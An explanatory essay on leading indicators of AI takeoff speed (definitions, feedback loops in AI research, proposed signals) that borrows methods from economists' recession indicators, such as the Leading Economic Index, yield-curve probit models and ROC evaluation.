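# Which AI milestones are leading indicators of takeoff speed

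## Takeoff speed and the signs proposed for it

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) advances from one specified level of capability or impact to a higher one. The lower level is usually near human ability, or near the point at which AI begins to matter to the whole economy, and the higher level is far beyond that. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff. Forecasts of its length range from months to decades, and some writers expect no takeoff at all. They disagree partly about how AI will develop and partly because they choose different starting and ending levels.

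### Where the clock starts and stops

The classic definition of takeoff speed is the time from AGI to superintelligence. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, credits this definition to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at practically all of them. Cotra finds both terms imprecise. It is hard to specify how "super" an intelligence must be without naming things it should be able to do.

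Tom Davidson, in a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, puts the start of takeoff much earlier. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate all of them, which is about where Bostrom's takeoff begins. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from making the necessary adjustments and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could take AI past 5%, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, which Davidson puts at about $100 trillion.

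This definition lets him calculate takeoff time by dividing a distance in effective compute by the speed at which effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a middle case in which the last stage needs about 3,000 times as much effective compute as the first and effective compute grows about twentyfold a year, so takeoff lasts a little under three years. More extreme inputs give half a year or sixteen years. In his report, simulations over a wide range of assumptions produce a median of 2.9 years, provided that full automation arrives by 2100. The median is 4.3 years if only tasks in software and hardware research are counted. For Bostrom's interval, Davidson's best guess is less than one year. Because the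 same framework gives rather different takeoff speeds for these three intervals, a forecast that omits its start and end points is close to useless.

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by results in the physical world. The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technology over the past twenty years or so. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all of their intellectual work. The number would be near one if there were no takeoff, while a hundred would mean a century of technological progress every year.

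Davidson's slides also distinguish capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI itself improves, from impact takeoff, the speed at which its effects on the world grow. His own measure concerns capabilities, since it counts what AI could do whether or not anyone has deployed it. Cotra's measure concerns impact, as does a common definition based on economic growth, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a gradual technology can fail to meet this definition of slow. If an AI sector starts at one-thousandth the size of the rest of the economy and triples every year while the rest stands still, total output grows by 0.2% in the first year, 0.6% in the second and 1.8% in the third, then by about 5% and 15%. Economic growth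 would accelerate sharply even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

Smooth progress can also be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to its neighbors but the slope is still dangerous to ski down.

### Speed and timelines

Timelines forecast when AI will reach a given level of capability, but not how quickly things will change afterwards. Cotra illustrates the difference with two worlds in which AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in the physical technologies in 2028. In the fast world, AI that has taken over AI research improves itself within months to something far beyond human ability. Physical technology barely advances during those months, then makes centuries' worth of progress in months or even days. In the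 slow world, the feedback loop needs robots, chip factories and the rest of the physical supply chain, so the same transformation takes years and its physical signs begin to appear before 2028. A forecaster could correctly predict the 2028 milestone without knowing which world was coming. Cotra suspects that many skeptics expect neither, and think automated science will speed research up modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

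Timelines and takeoff speed affect each other. In Davidson's model, takeoff is shorter if AGI is easier to build, partly because less further progress is needed. A measurement of speed can also shift a forecast of dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues drew on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put progress at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at about twice its historical rate. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Some disagreement about speed also comes from defining AGI differently. Cotra notes that people with the very shortest timelines tend to use a weaker definition of AGI, which makes their expected takeoff from AGI to superintelligence look longer than it would under a stricter one.

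### Levels, rates and acceleration

A hypothetical example shows what an indicator of takeoff speed must detect. Two laboratories each score their best model once a year on the same scale.

| Year | Laboratory A: score | Gain over the year | Laboratory B: score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 104 | 4 |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 112 | 8 |
| 3 | 130 | 10 | 124 | 12 |
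| 4 | 140 | 10 | 140 | 16 |
| 5 | 150 | 10 | 160 | 20 |
| 6 | 160 | 10 | 184 | 24 |

The score is the level, the yearly gain is the rate, and the change in that gain from one year to the next is the acceleration, which is zero for A and four points for B. In year 4 the two laboratories have the same score, but B's is rising 60% faster and will be 24 points higher than A's two years later. Someone who saw only the year 4 scores could not detect this difference.

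Each run of a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for testing models, measures performance at one point in time. Measuring the rate of progress requires results from two dates, and measuring acceleration requires at least three. The scale must also stay consistent, because gains on a test capped at 100% shrink near the top no matter how fast the underlying ability is growing.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines AI progress as accelerating only if each advance as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4 comes sooner than the last. It notes that such an advance has recently taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Under this definition, intervals of 24, 16 and 10 months between advances are acceleration. Intervals of 24, 24 and 24 months are steady progress, even though the inputs multiply each time, so a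 straight line of points is often the wrong picture of steady progress in AI.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it when it sees or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's own work must also be a plausible cause, since a surge in computing power could produce the same speedup. Because the threshold concerns the rate of progress, a company's model could get the top score on every public test without the company meeting it.

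### How AI could speed up AI research

Much of the case for a fast takeoff rests on an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion."

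The process could begin well before any machine reaches Good's standard. Suppose researchers at a company with a fixed stock of chips use AI to write the code for experiments, run them and sift the results. If one experiment yields a training method that gets a more capable model out of the same chips, the new model can take over more of the research, and the next improvement arrives sooner than it would have otherwise. This is the software feedback loop, which Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue could lead to accelerating, extremely fast progress. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that the leading companies already use AI extensively in their own research, above all for coding. In Davidson's simulation, with his best-guess inputs, the takeoff from 20% to 100% lasts about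 twelve years if human effort alone drives progress, and about five if AI does a growing part of the research and also enlarges the economy that pays for it.

Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how much each round yields. Good ideas may become harder to find, and automated researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect an initial speed-up when AI takes over the work, after which progress may slow again. Progress keeps accelerating only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. They think it about 50% likely that the software loop alone could meet this condition, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. So a laboratory that finds its rate of progress has doubled could be seeing a one-time speed-up or the start of sustained acceleration.

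The time needed to go round the loop matters as well. Training a new leading model takes about three months, by the same authors' estimate. Two slower loops run through hardware. AI that designs better chips must wait many months for factories to adopt the designs and print enough of them, and AI that builds more chip factories must wait years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability heads toward infinity at a finite date, is impossible unless the time for one round shrinks rapidly toward zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without meeting that condition. Others doubt the broader story, among them the futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

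### Signals that lead, coincide or lag

Economists who study recessions sort their statistics by timing, and their terms also apply here. A leading indicator moves before the event of interest, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves after it. The interval between a leading indicator's signal and the event is its lead time. A signal that no event follows is a false alarm.

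These labels depend on which event one has in mind and which world one is in. A jump in economic growth would coincide with an impact takeoff but would probably lag a capabilities takeoff, because businesses need time to put new systems to use. In Cotra's slow world, unusually quick improvement in robots or batteries would come early enough to serve as a warning. In her fast world, it would come after software had already advanced far, so a government that waited for it would act too late. Choosing an indicator therefore requires an assumption about how takeoff would happen, which is the question the indicator is supposed to help settle.

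### An early list, and the signals now in use

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Steve Newman, 2025) is one of the earlier attempts to list such signs. Newman described the slowest and fastest futures he could argue for, then looked for differences between them that the public would be able to see. In the slow future, AI excels at self-contained problems with clear answers, helps researchers but produces no conceptual breakthroughs, and has not transformed society by 2035. In the fast one, AI tools make AI developers more productive and the gains compound. Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and even in the fast future he struggled to imagine it arriving before the end of 2028 without a good deal of luck.

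His signs of the fast path included:

- reasoning that improves steadily and extends to problems without clear right answers
- work that draws on scattered company documents and other messy context
- resistance to tricks and scams
- wide use of agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal with little supervision, and of AI for steadily longer tasks
- adoption by people who are not enthusiasts
- larger models that still bring broad improvements
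- spending on data centers that keeps growing geometrically
- at least one fundamental breakthrough a year

On the fast path, he wrote, many of these should show major progress in 2025 and more or less all of them in 2026.

Newman was asking about timelines, so most of his signs are levels that AI either has or has not reached, often without a number attached. A world that reached all of them by 2026 could still go on to any of Cotra's three futures. The main exceptions are spending and breakthroughs, which he framed as rates. He thought the most important question was probably how much AI was accelerating AI research, but left it off the list because he doubted that anyone outside the leading laboratories would be able to see the answer. That doubt has proved partly justified. METR got inside access to Anthropic in 2026, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found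 most informative.

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, directly addresses takeoff speed. Its author would update strongly towards a fast takeoff if progress kept accelerating after chip supplies neared their limits, because extra chips could then no longer explain the acceleration. Large contributions from universities with only a few chips would also be evidence, because they would suggest that research does not depend on huge experiments. The author expected some evidence within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030.

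Forecasters now follow five kinds of signal. The most familiar is test results, either on single benchmarks or in combined scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many tests. A related signal is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) had based their forecasts on time horizon, but looked for alternatives because it is unclear what time horizon, if any, would be enough for a model to replace a company's human programmers.

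Pretraining loss measures an earlier stage of development. It is how badly a base model, one fresh from its first and largest round of training, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Measures of AI's part in AI research come closest to measuring the feedback loop directly. The main one is uplift, which is either the factor by which AI raises researchers' output or the factor by which it raises the overall pace of AI progress. The second figure is usually smaller. The last group is economic and covers revenue, investment, productivity and growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* favors direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators," which gives less warning but firmer evidence.

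## How economists choose and combine recession indicators

Much of modern recession forecasting goes back to a memorandum from the slump of 1937–38. A public agency wanted to know which statistics might give the first sign of recovery, so it asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organization that had spent years analyzing data on business cycles. In the resulting memorandum, *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, Mitchell and Burns (1938) compared the timing of 487 monthly and quarterly series, from share prices to orders for oak flooring, with past upturns in American business.

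Mitchell and Burns began by describing an ideal indicator. Its record would cover at least half a century. It would turn a fixed interval, preferably six months, before general business did, and move so smoothly that every change of direction meant something. Its swings would be large enough to recognize and would give some indication of the size of the coming change. Its relation to business activity would also give some confidence that the pattern would last. No series had all these properties. They kept 71 that had been tolerably consistent, mostly series that had done the same thing in at least two-thirds of past recoveries, whether that was leading, lagging, or turning within three months of the recovery. From these they chose the 21 they trusted most. Six entries from the short list show how much the series differed.

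| Series | Average lead at recoveries (months) | Earliest and latest turn | Business cycles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities of failed businesses | 9 | 17 months early, 6 late | 12 |
| Dow-Jones industrial share prices | 7 | 18 months early, 0 late | 10 |
| Inner tube production | 6 | 12 months early, 0 late | 3 |
| Residential building contracts | 4 | 9 months early, 0 late | 4 |
| Pig iron production | 3 | 13 months early, 1 late | 15 |
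| Factory employment | 0 | 2 months early, 1 late | 5 |

The series with the longest average leads also had some of the least predictable leads. Factory employment almost always turned within two months of the turn in the business cycle, but on average it gave no warning. Mitchell and Burns wanted both kinds on the list, the early series for any indication of what was coming and series like factory employment for confirmation.

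They acknowledged that the list would be hard to use. Most series typically moved in one direction for only two or three months at a time, so nobody could tell as it happened whether a rise during a slump was the start of a recovery or a brief interruption. In the autumn of 1932, a large proportion of the best indicators rose together with business, then fell back with it to a new low the following March. Some movements were unrelated to the business cycle. Building permits jumped in the spring of 1929 because New York City builders were hurrying to file plans before a new law restricted the height of apartment houses. Excluding New York, permits fell considerably. Relationships could also disappear. Railroad purchases had once risen strongly ahead of recoveries, but by 1938 they no longer did.

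For these reasons, Mitchell and Burns recommended following many series from different parts of the economy. They were doubtful about merging them into one index. They wrote that anyone could build an index that turned up a few months before every recovery since the First World War, but that it would not deserve much confidence until it had worked over several future cycles. They thought new orders were the most promising data for such an index, because goods are ordered before they are produced.

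### Scoring a series

The NBER drew up new lists in 1950 and 1960. A few years later Geoffrey Moore and Julius Shiskin reduced the growing collection of criteria to six, which they set out in *Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, part of a study they published in 1967:

- economic significance: how important the activity is in business cycles, and how well economists understand its role
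- statistical adequacy: how well the series measures that activity
- conformity: how regularly the series has risen in expansions and fallen in recessions
- timing: how consistently it has led, coincided or lagged at turning points
- smoothness: how easily a real change of direction stands out from monthly noise
- currency: how promptly new figures come out

NBER staff filled in a score sheet for each series, following rules the same study printed as *Instructions for Assigning Scores to Indicators*. Scoring made them ask the same questions about every series, though it still required judgment, especially about economic significance.

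Each criterion detects a different fault. Suppose a series fell six months before each of the last five recessions, but also fell four other times when no recession followed. Its timing would be excellent but its conformity poor, and a forecaster who checked only the recessions would miss the false alarms. Even a series with a six-month lead and perfect conformity would be of little use if each figure took eight months to publish, because the recession would have started before anyone saw the warning.

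### Agreeing on when a recession happened

Economists can score an indicator's timing and conformity only if they agree on when past recessions began and ended. Two economists who date a recession's start four months apart will disagree by four months about every indicator's lead.

Mitchell and Burns set their dates by successive approximation. They read trade and financial periodicals to learn when people at the time thought business was turning, checked those opinions against the statistics, and chose tentative dates. They then located the turns in each separate series and moved the tentative dates toward the months where those turns clustered. This is somewhat circular, because the series helped set the dates later used to judge them. When a slump had two equally low points, they generally took the later one, which they acknowledged made leads look more common than lags.

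The NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee maintains the chronology of US business cycles. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A recession runs from a peak, the last month of the expansion, to a trough, the last month of the recession. The committee does not formally use the common rule of thumb that two consecutive quarters of falling output make a recession. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee treats depth, diffusion (how widely the decline spreads) and duration as somewhat interchangeable, so an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another. The most recent recession lasted only from February to April 2020, but the committee counted it because activity fell so steeply in so many industries.

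Dating a recession takes time because the indicators seldom turn at the same time. In April 1991 the committee decided that a recession had started in July 1990. Hall's *The business cycle dating process* describes the four series that most influenced the decision: personal income without government transfers, sales in manufacturing and trade, employment, and industrial production. They peaked in different months, with income peaking in July. The committee also had to exclude people hired for the 1990 census from the employment figures.

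Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) tracks the main series that the committee follows and finds that they still diverge, with output growing briskly and the labor market indicators weaker. Using several series protects the committee from the quirks of any one of them, but the committee must then decide how much weight to give each.

Writers on takeoff speed have no such committee. They do not yet agree on which event an indicator should precede, as the definitions used by Bostrom, Davidson and Cotra show.

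### Measurement without theory

In 1946 Burns and Mitchell published a much larger book, *Measuring Business Cycles*. The economist Tjalling Koopmans reviewed it the next year in "Measurement without Theory." According to Hongo's *T.C. Koopmans "Measurement without Theory" (1947)*, his central complaint was that they had tried to measure cycles without an economic theory of the mechanism behind them.

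Koopmans opened by saying that Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler already had conceptions and models in mind when they began measuring the positions of the planets (reprinted in Hendry and Morgan 2012, *'Measurement without Theory' Debate*). He thought economists needed theory for three reasons. First, without it they had no good grounds for choosing what to measure. Second, without it they could not predict the effects of a change in policy or institutions, because they could not tell from a regularity in economic totals which decisions by households and firms had produced it. Third, without an explicit probability model, they could not tell whether a pattern in a handful of business cycles was more than chance.

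Rutledge Vining replied in 1949 that the statistical methods Koopmans favored were good for testing existing hypotheses, but that science also has to find hypotheses, and no proven technique exists for that. He also doubted that the available theory, which started from individual consumers and firms, was the right foundation for studying fluctuations in a whole economy. Koopmans answered, and Vining wrote a final rejoinder.

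Vining's defense is persuasive for the early exploration of a subject, and an indicator can give useful warnings before anybody understands why it works. But the railroad purchases in the 1938 study illustrate Koopmans's worry. Their record of leads gave no sign of when the leads would stop. Someone who understood why railroads had bought equipment early in a recovery might have noticed that the reason no longer held. Moore and Shiskin's criterion of economic significance partly meets this objection, since it requires a credible account of an activity's role, though not a full model.

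### What goes into the Leading Economic Index

The best-known American combination of indicators is the Leading Economic Index. The US Department of Commerce developed it and later handed it to the Conference Board, a business membership and research organization. The Conference Board (2026) says the index anticipates turning points by around seven months. A separate coincident index tracks the current state of the economy through payroll employment, income excluding transfers, sales and industrial production. The NBER committee also uses these four measures.

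Three of the leading index's ten components measure orders, which Mitchell and Burns had favored. These are manufacturers' new orders for consumer goods and materials, their new orders for capital goods excluding defense goods and aircraft, and an index of new orders from a survey by the Institute for Supply Management (ISM). Two components come from the labor market, average weekly hours in manufacturing and initial claims for unemployment insurance. Another is building permits for new private housing. The three financial components are the S&P 500 share index, a measure of credit conditions called the Leading Credit Index, and the gap between the ten-year Treasury yield and the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to one another overnight. The tenth component measures consumers' expectations for business conditions.

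Most of these indicators have a plausible reason to move early. Employers often shorten the working week before they lay anyone off, and builders need permits before they can build. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn later.

The components come in incompatible units, such as hours, dollars and percentages. The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* gives the procedure for combining them. For most components it starts with the symmetric percentage change from one month to the next:

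change = 200 × (new − old) / (new + old)

An ordinary percentage change is different for a rise and the fall that reverses it. Going from 100 to 110 is a rise of 10%, but going back is a fall of 9.1%. The symmetric formula gives 9.5% in both directions, so the two cancel out.

The Conference Board uses the monthly level of the interest-rate gap and the ISM survey, instead of the monthly change it uses for the other indicators. The gap therefore pulls the index down every month that short-term rates stay above long-term ones, not only in the month when they cross.

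The Conference Board next adjusts for volatility. Building permits can move by several percent in a month, whereas the average working week hardly changes, so a plain average would mostly follow the permits. To prevent this, the Board calculates the standard deviation of each component's monthly changes, a measure of how much they usually vary, and weights the component by one divided by that number. It then scales the weights to add up to one. In an older example in The Conference Board's *Updating the Composite Indexes*, the working week shortens from 41.8 to 41.4 hours, a symmetric change of −0.96%. Because hours are normally so steady, their weight is 0.278, compared with 0.1 if all ten components were weighted equally, and the change contributes −0.27 percentage points to the index.

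The weighted changes add up to the month's growth rate. The Conference Board then adds a small constant so that the leading index has the same long-run trend as the coincident index. With g standing for the adjusted growth rate, the new level is

new level = old level × (200 + g) / (200 − g)

which reverses the symmetric formula. A final rescaling sets the average for 2016 to 100.

### An index with three components

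A hypothetical index of three series illustrates the effect of weighting. In one month, the working week lengthens and share prices rise, while building permits fall.

| | Weekly hours | Building permits | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 40.0 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| This month | 40.2 | 1,440 | 5,100 |
| Symmetric change (%) | +0.50 | −4.08 | +1.98 |
| Standard deviation of monthly changes | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
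| One divided by the standard deviation | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Weight | 0.816 | 0.082 | 0.102 |
| Contribution | +0.41 | −0.33 | +0.20 |

The inverse standard deviations add up to 2.45, so the weight on hours is 2.00 / 2.45, or 0.816. The contributions sum to +0.28. If the coincident index has grown by an average of 0.15% a month and this index by 0.20%, the trend adjustment is −0.05. The month's growth is then 0.23%, which raises an index of 100 to 100.2.

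A simple average of the three changes would have been −0.53%, and the index would have fallen. The results differ because the index in effect weights each change by how unusual it is for that component. The drop in permits was the largest change in percentage terms, but it was less than one standard deviation, which is ordinary for permits. The increase in hours was a full standard deviation.

These weights don't measure how well a component predicts recessions. A steady series that had missed every recession would get a large weight if someone added it to the index. The quality of the index therefore depends on the earlier step of choosing components, where Moore and Shiskin's criteria apply. The Conference Board has changed the components several times as the economy has changed.

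### Turning the index into a warning

The index often falls for a month or two and then recovers, so the Conference Board uses a rule based on the duration, depth and diffusion of a decline. The NBER committee uses the same three criteria to identify recessions after the fact. The rule measures duration and depth together, using the index's annualized growth over the latest six months. Diffusion runs from 0 to 100, and a reading below 50 means that most components are weakening. As of 2026, the rule signals a recession when annualized six-month growth is below −4.3% and diffusion is 50 or lower.

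The depth threshold corresponds to a fall of about 2.2% in six months. Suppose the three-component index drops from 100.2 to 97.9 in that time. This fall of 2.3%, or about 4.5% at an annual rate, exceeds the threshold. If hours and permits have weakened while share prices have risen, only one of the three components is improving, so diffusion is about 33 and the rule signals a recession. If permits have collapsed but the other two components have risen, diffusion is about 67 and the rule gives no signal. The diffusion condition guards against local disturbances like the one New York's builders caused in 1929.

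The actual index fell by 1.1% in the second half of 2025 and by 0.3% in the first half of 2026, according to the Conference Board, or roughly 2.2% and 0.6% at annual rates. The index declined for a full year without coming near the threshold.

The result is binary. With diffusion at 40, a fall of 4.4% a year produces a signal and a fall of 4.2% does not, even though the two are practically the same economic news. A milder threshold would catch more recessions but also produce more false alarms.

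### A probability from a single series

The other main design uses one variable, usually the slope of the yield curve, to estimate the probability of a recession. The yield curve shows interest rates on government debt from short loans to long ones, and its slope is measured by the spread, which is the long rate minus the short rate. The spread is normally positive because lenders want a higher rate for tying up their money for ten years than for three months. The curve can invert, meaning the spread turns negative, when the central bank has raised short-term rates to restrain spending and investors expect a weaker economy to bring rates down later.

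The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a model of this kind. It takes the ten-year Treasury yield minus the three-month Treasury bill rate, averaged over a month, and estimates the probability that the United States will be in recession twelve months later. A straight-line equation would not do, because a large enough spread would give a probability below zero or above one. The bank uses a probit model instead, which passes the straight line through a bell curve:

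probability = Φ(a + b × spread)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. It rises from near 0% when z is very negative to 50% when z is zero and near 100% when z is very positive. To estimate a and b, economists label each past month 1 if it falls in a recession in the NBER chronology and 0 if not, and pair each label with the spread from a year earlier. They choose the values of a and b that make the observed sequence of ones and zeros most probable.

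The New York Fed's published coefficients, from data for January 1959 to December 2009, are a = −0.5333 and b = −0.6330. If the ten-year yield is 4.0% and the three-month rate is 4.5%, the spread is −0.5 percentage points. The sum inside the brackets is −0.5333 + 0.3165 = −0.2168, and about 41% of the bell curve lies to the left of that point. The model therefore puts the probability of being in recession a year later at 41%. Other spreads give these results:

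| Spread (percentage points) | Probability of recession in twelve months |
|---|---|
| +2.0 | 4% |
| +1.0 | 12% |
| 0 | 30% |
| −0.5 | 41% |
| −1.0 | 54% |

The effect of a one-point drop in the spread depends on where the spread starts. A drop from +2 to +1 adds eight percentage points to the probability of a recession, while a drop from 0 to −1 adds twenty-four. With these coefficients, the probability passes 50% only when the spread falls below about −0.84, so a slightly inverted curve still implies that a recession is less likely than not.

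A probability carries more information than a yes-or-no signal and lets people with different stakes choose their own thresholds. A company deciding whether to delay a factory might act at 30%, while one that merely wants to review its budget might act at 15%. The spread is also very timely, since markets produce it every trading day, and it isn't revised later. The weakness is that the forecast depends on one relationship. If a central bank pushes down long-term yields by buying large amounts of long-term bonds, the curve can flatten for a reason that has little to do with expected recession, and the equation has no other variable to correct for this. The leading index has nine other components, but it also includes an interest-rate gap, so warnings from the two methods are not fully independent.

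The New York Fed uses a probability model, as Koopmans demanded, but his worry about small samples remains. The model's coefficients come from about 600 months of data. Those months contain only eight recessions, and the months within each recession are far from independent, so one or two unusual cycles could shift the estimated probabilities considerably.

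## How recession indicators are tested, fail and get revised

The easiest way to test an indicator is to check whether it fits the past. An economist picks a series and a formula, applies them to old data and compares the results with the NBER's list of recessions. This is an in-sample test, because the economist uses the same data to build the formula and to judge it. A poor fit counts heavily against an indicator, but a good fit proves little because it can happen by luck. Suppose 100 series have no connection with recessions, and each has a 50% chance of falling before any given recession. About three of them will have fallen before all of the last five recessions, but each still has only a 50% chance of falling before the next one.

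An out-of-sample test is harder to pass. The economist fixes the formula using data up to some date and judges it only on later months. A real-time test also limits each forecast to figures available on the day of the forecast, because statistical agencies keep revising their data. In November 2026, Econbrowser reported that an annual revision had lowered estimated American industrial growth since January 2025 by about 1.4 percentage points, while another revision had raised estimated third-quarter growth in total output by 0.9 points at an annual rate.

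In the best-known real-time test of the Leading Economic Index, from 1991, Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch forecast monthly industrial production from its own past values, then tested whether adding the index improved the forecasts. They did this once with the fully revised index and again with the figures the Commerce Department had originally published. The revised index improved the forecasts substantially, but the original figures did not improve them at all.

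The revised history benefits from hindsight in two ways. It uses later figures for orders or working hours, which are usually more accurate than first estimates. It also applies formulas to years before they existed, because the Commerce Department had changed the components and weights from time to time.

The index has done better since. *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) found that it had significant real-time power to predict industrial production one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009. The paper also criticized the common shortcut of combining real-time figures for the index with final figures for production. No forecaster ever had that mixture of data, and using it made the index look less useful than it was.

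### Hits, false alarms and the ROC curve

An indicator's record also depends on how high a reading must be to count as a warning. Imagine ten years in which an indicator scaled from 0 to 100 gave these readings, sorted from highest to lowest:

| Reading | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession within a year? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

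The hit rate is the share of the four "yes" years in which the indicator gave a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the six "no" years in which it gave one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

| Warn when the reading is above | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 55 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 33 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

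The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an indicator's hit rate (vertical axis) against its false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. A larger area under the curve means a more useful indicator, as Econbrowser's *Receiver operating characteristics curve* explains. The area is 1 for a perfect indicator and about 0.5 for coin tosses. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" year has a higher reading than a randomly chosen "no" year. Here the "yes" year has the higher reading in 20 of the 24 possible pairs, so the area is 0.83.

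Economists can therefore compare indicators without first agreeing on a threshold. In *Evaluating the Classification of Economic Activity into Recessions and Expansions*, Berge and Jorda (2011) asked how well the NBER committee sorts months into recessions and expansions. They also asked which indexes best capture the current state of the economy, which indicators best predict turning points, and how far ahead those indicators can predict them.

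The best indicator depends on how much warning one wants. Levanon, Ozyildirim and colleagues (2011), in *Comprehensive Benchmark Revisions for The Conference Board Leading Economic Index*, used a different measure, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a recession as 1 and no recession as 0. Lower scores are better. Their results for 1959 to early 2011 include these:

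| Indicator | Score one to two quarters ahead | Score two to three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Initial unemployment claims | 0.173 | 0.249 |
| Interest-rate spread | 0.201 | 0.191 |
| Building permits | 0.204 | 0.231 |
| Share prices | 0.214 | 0.255 |
| Whole leading index, before its 2011 revision | 0.151 | 0.177 |

The index outperformed each of its components at both leads. The best single component was unemployment claims at the shorter lead and the interest-rate spread at the longer one. These scores are in-sample, however, and the next case shows that such scores can guarantee little.

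### The recession of 1990

In 1989 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson introduced an experimental index that gave the probability of a recession six months later. They had chosen its seven leading indicators from a short list of 55 and fitted the model to data from January 1959 to September 1988. Tallies in Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, give its record on those old data at three thresholds:

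| Warn when the probability is at least | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 of 49 months (51%) | 7 of 281 months (2%) | 22% |
| 50% | 37 of 49 months (76%) | 16 of 281 months (6%) | 30% |
| 25% | 45 of 49 months (92%) | 34 of 281 months (12%) | 43% |

The area under the ROC curve for these figures is roughly 0.92. The last column looks much worse than the false-alarm rate because expansion months outnumbered recession months by nearly six to one, so false alarms in even a small percentage of expansion months added up to many false warnings. If recessions had been ten times rarer, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, about three in four warnings at a 75% threshold would have been false. An indicator can therefore have a good ROC curve and still give mostly false warnings if the event is rare enough.

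A forecaster also wants probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that recessions follow about 30% of the forecasts that put the chance at 30%. But a calibrated forecast can still give no warning of a recession. In a comment printed with Stock and Watson's paper, the economist Kenneth Wallis pointed out that a forecaster who announced a 14.6% chance of recession every month would have been perfectly calibrated over the period, because recessions occurred that often.

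The out-of-sample test began well. Until the spring of 1990, the typical error in the companion forecast of economic growth was half what it had been on the old data. The model correctly predicted a slowdown in 1989, and its recession probability peaked at 32% that March before falling back. The economy then peaked in July 1990 and went into recession. The six-month-ahead probability was 3% in both July and August, and it stayed below 20% throughout. In August the model forecast growth at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months, but Stock and Watson's measure of activity shrank at a rate of 7.3%. The model did detect the recession once it was under way, with its probability that the economy was currently in recession rising from 28% in October to 80% in November.

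Stock and Watson then looked for the cause of the failure. Changing the definition of a recession, even to allow recessions of only four months, made little difference. Simpler models with the same indicators and fewer estimated quantities failed by about as much, so the model's complexity didn't explain the failure either. Data revisions had been large, with estimates of the fall in industrial production that October ranging from almost 11% to 7.6% at an annual rate. But using revised data typically changed the growth forecast by less than 0.4 percentage points, partly because the model relied heavily on interest rates and other financial data that are not revised.

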